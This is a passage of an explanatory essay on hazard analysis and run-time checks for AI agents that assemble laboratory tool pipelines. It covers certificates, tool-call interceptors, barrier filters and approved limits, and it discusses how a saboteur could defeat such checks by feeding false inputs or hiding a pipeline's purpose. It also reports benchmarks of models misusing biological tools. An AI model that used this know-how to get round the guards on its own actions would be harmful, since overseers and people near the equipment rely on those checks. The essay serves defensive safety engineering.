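Estimates of the effort vary with the system and the depth of the analysis. Sulaman, Abbas and colleagues (2014) judged that STPA required moderate effort for the car system, and the later study found no major difference in time between STPA and FMEA. The students needed more time for STPA. Mylius describes a trial at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. According to Google, they found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

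That could be well worth the effort for a service that runs for years. Most assembled pipelines don't justify months of work, because they may run only once. Reusing the analysis of the robot and reactor would spread part of that work over hundreds of runs.

### Could a language model do the work?

Mylius argues that a systematic method lets language models do more of the analysis and reduces the burden on experts. This is plausible because much of STPA is repetitive. A model could check each command in a pipeline against the four kinds of unsafe control action and draft a table in minutes. But this is a prediction, and any measurement of the time saved would have to include the time experts spend checking the drafts.

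Leveson and Thomas report that learning the system and answering technical questions usually take more than three quarters of the analysis time. If that share held for their 300-hour factory analysis, a model that did only the remaining work, even perfectly, would save less than 75 hours.

A model could save more effort if it also helped people learn the system. This may be easier for an assembled pipeline than for a factory, because the tools' descriptions and the agent's calls already exist as text. That text doesn't include the vessel's cooling capacity, but the model could ask for it. A question such as "What is the cooling margin at 2 litres?" would have been enough to prevent the accident.

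Checking the model's output also takes time. If a model proposed 200 scenarios and a chemist spent five minutes on each, the review would take almost 17 hours. A chemist in a hurry might approve the list without reading it, and the analysis would then offer little more protection than a person's unused right to refuse a tool call.

The analysis may also miss hazards if the agent that assembled the pipeline carries it out. An agent that didn't connect volume with cooling when it planned the run may not do so when it looks for hazards, much as Ariane 5's backup unit had the same fault as the primary. Using a different model might help, but it could have learned from similar texts and have the same gaps. A laboratory could test for this by giving the analysing model several old pipelines with known hazards, including some hazards that arise only when three tools interact, and counting the hazards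 it misses and the false alarms it raises.

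## What can be checked when a pipeline exists only once an agent assembles it?

A test on old pipelines shows how well a model finds known hazards, but it can't rule out unknown ones. A laboratory also can't test every combination of tools in advance. At one test a second, a computer could try all 3.6 million pairs of ToolUniverse's 2,700 tools in 42 days, but every pair in the reactor example would have passed. Testing the 19.7 billion ordered chains of three would take about 620 years. A thousand computers could do that in under eight months, but they would need almost 1,700 years for the chains of four.

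Even these figures underestimate the testing needed. They count one test per chain, but the reactor chain is safe at 1 litre and unsafe at 2, so a single test can miss a hazard. Some tests also need a real reactor and take hours. An update to a single tool would put about 22 million of the three-tool results out of date.

### Checking only the pipeline about to run

The agent will run only a few of these chains on any given day, and Rushby (2007), in *Just-in-Time Certification*, proposed moving part of the approval to the time of use. He was writing about systems that configure themselves at installation or while running. Such a system may have a huge number of possible configurations, yet each installed copy may use only one. If only one configuration existed, a certifier would compare it directly with the requirements. Rushby proposed having software make the same comparison just before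 the system starts, for the one configuration it is about to use.

This works only for the parts of an approval that software can calculate, so people still have to make the judgements beforehand. Each component would also have to publish a model, a machine-readable description of what it does and what it needs to operate safely. Software could compare these models before connecting the components, or use them to generate a monitor that blocks unsafe steps.

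Rushby argued that a check at run time could be more credible than one at design time. Designers have to anticipate every state the system might enter, whereas a run-time check has to consider only the states the system can reach from its current state, perhaps for a short time ahead. For the reactor, the run-time check has to consider only one recipe, one vessel and one volume.

The models have to describe the physical process as well as the data. Rushby's example is a jet engine with a thrust reverser, whose doors may blow off if the engine delivers more than idle thrust while they are unlatched. Studying only the messages between the two control programs would not reveal this. In 2007, some software already assembled itself from published descriptions of services, but Rushby found little in those descriptions beyond data formats and vocabulary. A typical MCP tool entry doesn't contain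 much more.

### Certificates with conditions

Rushby called his paper a manifesto and did not report a working system. Schneider and Trapp later developed the idea into conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts. *Overture*, an introduction to the method from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, explains that a ConSert lists the guarantees a component can give, the demands it makes on other components, and the evidence it needs at run time, such as a sensor reading or an engineer's approval of the installation. The demands and evidence required for each guarantee are joined with "and" and "or". Engineers derive all this from an ordinary safety argument, adding a demand wherever the argument depends on somebody else's system.

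When components connect, software uses the certificates to check whether the guarantees of some could satisfy the demands of others. While the components run, it uses the certificates to check whether the evidence still holds. A guarantee and a demand match only if they concern the same type of service and the same quantity, and their ranges are compatible. For example, a guaranteed delay of at most 3 milliseconds satisfies a demand for at most 5. Numbers include units, so software can detect a Fahrenheit value where a component requires Celsius.

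Fraunhofer IESE describes a robot that picks parts from boxes while a person works beside it. The robot's certificate requires enough time for it to stop before anyone can reach it. A laser scanner monitors the surrounding floor, and its certificate guarantees a minimum time before a person arrives, assuming people move at 1.6 metres per second. Extending the scanned zone by 0.8 metres therefore adds half a second. If that half second is all the time available, and the robot needs 0.7 seconds to stop from full speed but 0.4 seconds from a reduced speed, the certificates match only at the reduced speed, so the robot works slowly.

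The reactor pipeline could use the same kind of matching, which is assume-guarantee reasoning carried out by software at the moment of connection. Suppose the robot guarantees that a batch will not overheat if the recipe has a cooling margin above 1 and the coolant is flowing. The extractor still guarantees only that its quantities match the paper. The scaling tool could guarantee a margin above 1 after scaling, provided the original margin was high enough. Because the matching compares fixed ranges and does not calculate cube roots, the tool's author would list several levels:

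| Scale-up of at most | Original cooling margin demanded |
|---|---|
| 8 times | above 2 |
| 27 times | above 3 |
| 64 times | above 4 |
| 125 times | above 5 |
| 216 times | above 6 |

The agent proposes 2 litres, a 200-fold scale-up, so the last row applies. The scaling tool can meet the robot's requirement, but only if the original margin is above 6. The extractor does not guarantee any margin, so the match fails before the robot has mixed anything, and the unmet requirement shows that the original margin is the missing number.

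If the chemist then measures the original margin and gets 5, the software will still refuse 2 litres. It will accept a scale-up of 64, or 640 mL, so the chemist can make the product in four batches of 500 mL. Two batches of 1 litre would also have been safe, with a margin of 1.08, but the software would refuse them because a scale-up of 100 falls in the row that requires an original margin above 5. With more rows in the table, the software would refuse fewer safe runs.

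The example works because all three certificates use the term "cooling margin" and the scaling tool's author considered heat. Fraunhofer IESE expects standards bodies to define the vocabulary for each field. That is realistic for farm machinery, where manufacturers know roughly how a tractor and a baler will work together, but much harder for a catalogue that covers most of science. The matching also requires a chain without loops, and an agent that read the reactor's temperature and adjusted the dosing would create a loop.

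### Rules on data flow and tool order

For tools that have no such certificates, *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* proposes simpler labels and a set of rules. Aarya Doshi and five colleagues begin with an adapted form of STPA. Analysts list the people an agent could affect, including those who never use it, and what each of them values. They reverse each value to get a loss. They then ask which behaviour of the agent could cause each loss, decide which losses are important enough to address, and write requirements. This is probably quicker than the Handbook's procedure, but it leaves out the control structure and the four kinds of unsafe control action, so it gives analysts less help in finding commands that come too late or stop too soon.

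In their example, an agent resolves calendar clashes using three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email. A user's new appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the agent's email to colleagues reveals the appointment, even though every tool worked and nobody attacked the system.

The user values privacy and the colleagues value prompt notice, so the agent must keep private details out of its emails and must tell people about changes. Software can't enforce requirements as loose as these. Doshi and colleagues turn them into two precise rules:

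- The details of an event are private to the people attending it, and anything derived from them is at least as private. An email must not contain data that its recipient may not see.
- One email to each person attending must directly follow every change to an event.

The first rule limits where data can flow, and the second fixes the order of tool calls. A program separate from the agent would intercept each call and apply one of four treatments. The reactor examples below are invented.

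| Treatment | Calendar agent | Reactor pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Private data going into an email | A recipe without a volume limit going to the robot |
| Require | An email to each person attending after a change | A cooling calculation after every scale-up |
| Allow without asking | The first notice of a change to each person attending | A repeat of a run that has already worked at the same volume |
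| Ask the user | Including private information in an email | The first run at more than ten times the published volume |

Developers could block every email the agent writes after reading the calendar, which would prevent the leak but also stop most useful notices. Less strictly, they could hide unrelated events from the model before it writes, or ask for confirmation only when a recipient is outside the company.

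The intercepting program needs information about which data are private and which tools can send them out. MCP's existing notes on tools are optional and untrusted, so Doshi and colleagues would require at least three labels: what a tool can do (read, write or execute), whether its data are confidential, and whether its output is verified or untrusted. A label can also be set to "unsure", which could trigger a question to the user.

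These three labels would not have prevented the reactor accident, because the recipe is public, its source is trustworthy, and the robot has permission to act. The scheme allows additional labels, so a laboratory could add one for the largest volume anyone has tested, but somebody would first have to realise that volume matters.

The evidence for the scheme comes from checking a model. Doshi and colleagues described the labelled tools in Alloy, a language for specifying systems in logic. Alloy's analyser checks every sequence of events up to a chosen length. It quickly found ways for private data to reach an outside email when the rules were left out, but found none when they were included. Harmless sequences, such as creating an event, moving it and notifying people, were still possible under the rules.

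Doshi and colleagues conclude that violations cannot occur with the given tools, but their check supports this only within its bounds. If the analyser stops at ten steps, it will miss a leak that takes twelve. The model also assumes that the labels are correct. They had not yet built the policy engine, the program that would intercept real tool calls, so nobody has measured how many leaks it would stop or how often it would interrupt people.

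### Keeping a running reactor within its limit

A pump can be slowed as well as stopped, so only allowing or blocking calls is a crude way to control it. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a framework for laboratories in which AI plans experiments and robots carry them out, uses a method from control theory called a control barrier function. The designers choose a function h of the laboratory's state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary, which counts as safe, and negative outside it.

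For the reactor recipe, the hazard analysis put the limit at 1.25 litres. If V is the volume in the vessel, in litres, and the robot adds all the ingredients in the right proportions, a suitable function is

h = 1.25 − V.

Checking only that h is positive isn't enough, because a fast pump may overshoot before it can stop. The barrier condition therefore also limits how quickly h may fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −γh,

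where γ is a constant that the designers choose. When h is small, it may fall only slowly. If the robot adds liquid at a rate u, then h falls at the same rate, and the condition becomes

u ≤ γ(1.25 − V).

Suppose that γ is 0.1 per minute and the agent orders 2 litres at a steady 0.1 litres per minute.

| Volume in the vessel | Highest rate allowed | Rate the robot uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 L | 0.125 L/min | 0.1 L/min |
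| 0.25 L | 0.1 L/min | 0.1 L/min |
| 0.75 L | 0.05 L/min | 0.05 L/min |
| 1 L | 0.025 L/min | 0.025 L/min |
| 1.2 L | 0.005 L/min | 0.005 L/min |

A filter between the agent and the pumps passes a command unchanged if it meets the condition. Otherwise, the filter makes the smallest change needed for the command to meet it. The vessel contains 1.2 litres after about 32 minutes and never quite reaches 1.25 litres, whatever the agent commands.

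In chemistry, the smallest change to a command will not always preserve its scientific purpose, although *Safe-SDL* says it does. If the robot adds the ingredients one after another, a batch that stops short will have the wrong proportions, and the hazard analysis showed that ending a run too soon can be dangerous. The filter also depends entirely on the limit, so if someone has overestimated the original cooling margin, it will let the robot exceed the true limit.

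A laboratory would usually do better to refuse the 2-litre run before it starts. *Safe-SDL* includes a procedure for this, modelled on database transactions. The software records the agent's request, reserves the equipment, simulates the whole operation, and tests the simulated states against the limits. The robot acts only after these steps, and sensors then confirm the result. The reservation would also help prevent the repeated "start the run" command that doubled the batch in the earlier analysis.

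*Safe-SDL* describes a case in which an AI planner issues a command to add a catalyst in a single dose. The simulation predicts a temperature spike to 300 °C, so the software rejects the command and suggests slower addition. The planner then proposes adding the catalyst dropwise over 30 minutes, and this version passes. *Safe-SDL* presents this as a documented intervention but identifies neither the reaction nor the reactor, so the case is a useful explanation of the procedure but weak evidence that it works. The simulation also needs a value for the heat the reaction releases, which nobody in the reactor example had looked up.

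### An agent with approved limits

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from a chemistry laboratory at the University of Toronto, where an agent operated a real instrument that separates the chemicals in a sample and measures their mass. People prepared 28 samples to compare six oxidant systems for making a dye. The agent chose the order of the measurements, interpreted the results and decided which samples to measure again.

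Before the agent could start, a researcher had to approve the goal, the measurement method, the amount per injection, the number of injections and the list of permitted samples. The researcher also had to switch on the agent's ability to act. Software on the laboratory's server and on the instrument's computer checked every request, and the agent had no other route to the instrument.

The agent made 465 tool calls during the campaign, and the checks refused or deferred 12 requests:

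| Reason for refusal or delay | Requests |
|---|---|
| The agent had just made the same call | 3 |
| The sample was already in the queue | 3 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The experiment already had a set of limits | 2 |
| The researcher had not yet switched on the agent's ability to act | 1 |
| The queue was full | 1 |

Half of the refusals stopped the agent from repeating a command, so duplicate commands are a real danger. At one point the agent worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 samples and analysing 16 results. It identified potassium permanganate as the best oxidant, and a separate analysis in the manufacturer's software confirmed this.

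About 20 minutes after approving a limit of 20 injections for the campaign, the researcher asked for every sample to be measured and raised the limit to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change was made directly in the database, bypassing the approval step. It did no harm, and the campaign used only 20 injections. In a reactor laboratory, a change made this way could raise a volume limit without anyone recalculating the cooling.

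Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the emergency stop, and that their checks are operational rather than chemical. The software can enforce a maximum volume, but it can't determine whether an experiment is dangerous. The agent drafts the limits and an expert reviews them, so if the agent left out a maximum volume, the expert would have to notice.

The same team also replayed the stored results in 23 simulated campaigns to test how a tight limit on injections affects the agent's usefulness. With one or two injections, the agent never identified the best sample. With four, it succeeded in two campaigns out of three, and with eight or more, it always did. It typically measured the best sample on about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. In the one campaign that allowed all 28 injections, it took until the 21st. A moderately strict limit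 therefore barely reduced the agent's usefulness here, although the test covered one model and one set of samples.

### Wrong labels and missing rules

All of these checks rely on tool labels that may be wrong. Doshi and colleagues think a company can probably trust the labels on its own tools. For an open catalogue, they suggest using only trusted suppliers or certifying the labels, and perhaps one day checking some labels against the tools' code.

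Rushby foresaw that a faulty component might publish a wrong model of itself. As remedies, he considered trusting only components that can reliably detect their own faults, or comparing several components. Suppose three thermometers give ranges of 58–62 °C, 59–63 °C and 70–74 °C for the same temperature. If at most one is faulty, the true value must lie within at least two of these ranges, so it is between 59 and 62 °C.

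A second source helps only if it doesn't share the first one's error. Ariane 5's backup unit failed because it shared the primary unit's error. *Safe-SDL* describes a synthesis in which an unexpected by-product had the same mass as the intended product. The measurement couldn't distinguish them, so the automated system continued and produced a complex mixture. Two more instruments of the same type would have given the same result, so the remedy was to add a different type of measurement.

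A missing rule is harder to detect than a wrong label. Like Spera's closure check, these methods find only combinations that break a written rule. If the recipe also gives off gas, a 1-litre batch could pass every check on heat and still burst a sealed vessel. A laboratory can refuse any recipe that lacks a value for a listed property, as in the ConSert example, where the cooling margin was missing, but it can't do this for a property nobody has listed.

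Adding more rules and refusing more runs would reduce the risk, but it would also block some safe runs. In the ConSert example, a recipe with an original margin of 5.9 would be safe at 2 litres, but the table would reject it. Asking a person about every doubtful case could be slow. If a researcher had spent 30 seconds confirming each of the 465 tool calls in Toronto, it would have taken almost four hours. Doshi and colleagues also warn that people who receive too many such requests stop paying attention, so they propose asking only when a decision could lead to a real loss.

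They also prefer agents built for a single task, because a general-purpose agent's scope makes precise safety requirements hard to write. They add that in high-stakes settings it may be right to give an agent very little autonomy or not to use one at all. In saying so, they concede part of the case against assembled pipelines. The strongest guarantees are available when someone already knows what the pipeline is for, and such a pipeline is much more like a designed one. The Toronto agent, for example, had a single instrument and a fixed list of approved methods.

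A laboratory can get some of this benefit without restricting the whole pipeline. It could let the agent combine search and calculation tools freely, but allow only a few commands to reach the robot, each with its own required information and limits. There may be billions of ways to produce a recipe, but every recipe would have to pass the same check before the run starts. Pipelines that produce only a number or a written conclusion are harder to protect this way, because people can act on the result without sending it through any particular command.

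## What changes when the person assembling the pipeline intends harm?

A volume limit in the robot's controller stops a 2-litre batch whether the chemist is careless or malicious, because the controller only compares the batch's volume with the limit. But the limit depends on information that someone has to supply. For the reactor recipe, the limit is V₀ × M₀³, and the researcher has to provide M₀, the original cooling margin. If the researcher enters 6 instead of the true value, 5, the limit rises from 1.25 to 2.16 litres, and the robot accepts the 2-litre batch, which will overheat.

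A typing error would have the same effect on the vessel, and this similarity is the starting point for extending hazard analysis from accidents to attacks.

### From accidents to attacks

Safety engineers have traditionally dealt with unintended harm and security engineers with intentional harm, mostly working separately. In *Systems thinking for safety and security*, Young and Leveson (2013) proposed STPA-Sec, a security method based on STPA. The analyst first identifies the losses and the vulnerable states that lead to them, then considers attackers as one of several reasons the system might enter such a state.

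Most of the procedure is the same as in STPA, but in the last step, the scenarios that explain unsafe commands also include deliberate acts. In the reactor example, the agent might keep the reagent flowing past the planned temperature because the thermometer has stuck at one reading, or because someone has replaced its readings with false ones. Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged centrifuges, exploited a similar mismatch between their real speed and the speed the control system registered.

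Starting from losses is practical because defenders rarely know who will attack or how, but they usually know which losses would be unacceptable. The list of those losses is also much shorter than the list of possible attackers and methods. A defence built against one kind of attacker may fail against another, even a less skilled one, whereas a constraint on the system's state applies to insiders and outsiders alike.

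The early case for the method was thin, resting on argument and a few case studies. A formal comparison with red teams, who attack a system to test it, was not due to finish until spring 2014. Hirata (2016), in *Integrated safety and security analysis*, also objected that STPA-Sec does not describe how safety and security teams should share information to detect conflicts between their constraints. In the reactor laboratory, a safety officer might want anyone in the room to be able to stop the reagent, while a security officer might want the robot to obey only authorised staff. Both constraints are sensible, but they conflict when someone without authorisation needs to stop the reagent.

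### An assembler who wants the hazard

When someone misuses harmless tools, the tools work as specified, and the person who connects them is the source of the hazard. In a typical attack, by contrast, an outsider or a disloyal employee interferes with a system that its owner wants to keep safe.

Much of the analysis still applies. The losses and hazards are the same, and Spera's proof that two safe sets of capabilities can be unsafe together does not involve motive. In the control structure, a malicious user is, from the agent's position, another controller giving it an unsafe command, which is one of the four general causes in the *STPA Handbook*. An analyst would then ask who enforces limits on the user. In a laboratory the safety officer can do so, but there may be nobody to do so when a person runs an agent at home with tools from a public catalogue.

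Some of the usual remedies, however, don't work against a saboteur. Better information can correct a controller's wrong model of the process, but a saboteur's model may already be accurate. A note that the scaling tool "does not check whether the larger volume can be cooled" gives an honest chemist a reason to stop, but confirms to a saboteur that the tool won't block the step. This is a poor reason to remove the note, since honest users need it and a saboteur who knows some chemistry learns little from it, but a laboratory can't count it as protection against misuse.

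Estimates based on chance also no longer apply. Suppose three independent safeguards each fail in one run in 100. All three will fail together in about one run in a million, which might be acceptable for accidents. But a saboteur who knows when each one fails can wait for a run in which all three fail, or cause one. Similarly, a malicious user can search for a rare, harmful combination of tools that an honest agent might never build.

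Finally, the assembler may control what reviewers see. In the reactor analysis, the researcher saw one tool call at a time because nobody had designed a better display. The laboratory could correct this by showing the whole chain. A malicious assembler, however, has a reason to prevent any reviewer from seeing the whole chain. A safeguard that relies on the assembler to disclose the pipeline's purpose or report the cooling margin therefore protects only against mistakes. To guard against sabotage, the laboratory needs to collect its own information, for instance by measuring the margin and recording every command that reaches the robot.

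### A precedent in secrecy law

The US government has long had to decide whether harmless pieces of information can become harmful together. It classifies information, which restricts who may see it, when disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. Under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), officials may also classify a compilation of items that are individually unclassified. The compilation has to reveal an additional association or relationship that satisfies two conditions:

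- It meets the order's normal standards for classification. Among other things, the government must own, produce or control the information, and an authorised official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause.
- The individual items do not otherwise reveal it.

The second condition closely resembles the joint rule in Spera's proof. The order remains in force, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) by ISOO, the office that oversees the classification system. The Federation of American Scientists found the same wording for this rule in the previous order and reported that the Navy had told its classifiers to pay more attention to compilations. The US Department of Defense requires authorised officials to decide which compilations are classified and to record this in the guides that other staff follow, according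 to its *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025).

Quist's *Classification of Compilations of Information*, first published as an article in 1992 under an earlier order, argues against classifying a compilation to which the compiler has added nothing substantive. An adversary can collect the same unclassified items, so secrecy would cost money without protecting anything. If the whole is secret, at least one part should have been secret from the start. Quist compares this to cutting a classified photograph into puzzle pieces, where some key piece has to stay classified or anyone can put the picture back together.

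Quist also argues that releasing an unclassified item by definition does no damage to national security, so releasing any number of such items adds up to zero damage. This works only if damage adds up item by item, and the harm from the reactor's three tools does not. Quist accepts that information can be classified because of its association with other information, but treats that as a separate subject, so part of the disagreement is about what to call a compilation.

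Another objection concerns where to draw the line. Quist cites a hypothetical case in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified. It is unclear whether a list of 23 silos, or of 499, should be classified. Staff who have to decide when a list is "substantially complete" are making a decision that the rules reserve for more senior officials.

The courts have disagreed too. A newspaper reporter asked the US Army for resource ratings of all 168 of its major combat units. An Army regulation described a single unit's ratings as unclassified, although the Army disputed that reading. The trial court ordered the Army to release the ratings and pointed out that separate people could each request those of one unit. The Army said it would have noticed such an attempt early, but the court was not persuaded. In 1982 an appeals court reversed that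 decision and accepted that the ratings were more sensitive together than separately.

For tools, the trial court's point is harder to answer. A tool's owner normally sees only the calls to that tool, so protecting a combination requires someone who can see requests across several tools and users. Quist's remedy of restricting one key piece avoids this problem, but only if that piece is hard to replace. A laboratory gains nothing by withholding the scaling tool, because anyone can multiply by 200. The robot is much harder to replace, and the laboratory already controls access to it.

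The idea that harmless pieces can be harmful together is also easy to overuse. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, calls it uncontroversial as fact but notes that people usually offer it as an argument in disputes over secrecy. Charles Davis of the University of Missouri found in a study that the government's claims of this kind were often too broad, according to Defense Media Network. Almost any scientific tool could contribute to some harmful chain, so that possibility is a weak reason to restrict it. The executive order requires that an official be able to identify or describe the damage, and the same requirement would be useful here.

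### Testing a model together with its tools

People who evaluate AI systems also choose between judging the parts and judging the whole. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, found that adversaries could misuse models in combination even when each model was safe on its own. Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 test language models together with specialised biological software.

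Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, observe that earlier biosecurity assessments mostly examined language models or biological AI models in isolation. ABLE measures how well an agent can use biological models as tools in work with both beneficial and harmful applications. It has one planning task and eight execution tasks. Fifteen language models attempted each task ten times. Seven refused every task, and one scored perfectly at least once on each of the eight execution tasks.

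That result is less alarming than it sounds, because the model succeeded at different tasks on different attempts and was given the correct answers to earlier steps where it needed them. Cai and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's success rates to estimate how often it would complete the full sequence, which gives about 3 per cent for the best model. Eleven human experts attempted three of the tasks. They matched or beat every model on one, and the best models beat them on the other two.

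In *DRYLAB-Bench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how much biological tools add to the risk from a language model. They gave 15 models 30 scenarios with a harmful goal and scored the resulting designs against existing laboratory measurements, so nobody had to make anything dangerous. A score of zero means a design is about as risky as the average one measured, and each point is one standard deviation. The pooled score was 0.359 without tools and 0.475 when the models had tools and several rounds to revise their answers. The share of designs in the riskiest tenth rose from 21.4 to 23.5 per cent.

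So the models reached about three quarters of the higher score without the tools. The rest can't be credited to the tools alone, because the models with the tools also had more chances to improve their answers. Wang and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by giving models extra rounds without tools, but found the results too noisy to rely on.

To show how much risk comes from combining the model and the tools, an evaluation must measure how often people succeed with neither, with each alone, and with both. Suppose people succeed at a task 5 per cent of the time with neither, 20 per cent with the model and 15 per cent with the tools. If the two benefits added up, people with both would succeed 30 per cent of the time. If they instead succeeded 50 per cent of the time, the combination itself would have contributed 20 percentage points.

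DRYLAB-Bench compares a language model using tools with the model alone, but its three main settings do not include the tools without a language model. ABLE's main results include neither comparison. Its human experts are a useful reference point for model performance, but they do not show how much models or people gain from the tools. Both benchmarks also measure work on a computer, which is only part of what someone would need to cause physical harm.

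### Does the user belong to the system?

In DRYLAB-Bench the harmful goal is part of the test, but a real user can keep it private. Some people therefore think the hazard lies in the user's intent. Two researchers might run the same tools in the same order on the same data, one to develop a treatment and the other to cause harm. An inspection of only the tools and their connections would give the same result for both, so it would either block the honest researcher or approve the malicious one. People who hold this view would put more effort into checking users and controlling access to equipment than into inspecting pipelines.

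Checking users is also difficult. Suppose 1 user in 10,000 intends harm, and a check detects 99 per cent of malicious users but also flags 1 per cent of honest ones. Among 10,000 users, it would flag about 100 honest people and one malicious one. Reviewing all 101 might be worthwhile if the possible loss were grave enough, but it would be hard to justify for a tool that draws graphs.

The opposing view counts the user and the purpose as parts of the system. Jones and colleagues cite Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that safety inherently depends on the context in which a model is deployed. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson makes the same point about the valve. On this view, the same tools with a different user make a different system, so an inspection that leaves out the user is incomplete.

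The two sides can agree that inspecting the tools won't reveal a hidden purpose. They disagree about where the system ends. Leveson and Thomas advise drawing the boundary around whatever the designers can control, which suggests that the answer depends on who does the analysis. A laboratory can decide who uses its robot and ask what a run is for, so its users belong inside the boundary. The managers of a catalogue with anonymous users have no such control. For them, intent is outside the boundary, like the wind around a nuclear plant, and they have to plan for the worst case.

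The argument from intent also depends on the kind of loss, and is much stronger for pipelines that produce information than for those that control equipment. An overheating reactor is hazardous whatever the user wanted, and a thermometer can help detect the overheating. But a written design may be identical whether the user is honest or malicious, until someone acts on it.

When the hazard lies in the user's intent, a component certificate is no evidence against misuse, because it shows only that the tool works, and the tool works for malicious users too. Greater reliability can even help them. If three tools each work 80 per cent of the time, independently, a chain of all three works about 51 per cent of the time. If each works 99 per cent of the time, the chain works about 97 per cent of the time.

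A certificate would be more useful if it treated the user as part of the system, because it could then name the users and purposes for which the approval holds, much as an FAA data sheet defines a component's usage domain. But somebody has to check those conditions each time, and the tool's author usually can't. A certificate that covers only "trained staff at approved laboratories" helps if a laboratory checks who is using the tool, but does very little if anyone can download it.

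To certify a safeguard against sabotage, testers need to try to get around it as well as run the ordinary tests. An ordinary test of the robot's volume limit would confirm that the controller rejects a 2-litre batch when M₀ is 5. Testers trying to get around the limit would start by checking whether the controller accepts a value of M₀ that nobody has measured.
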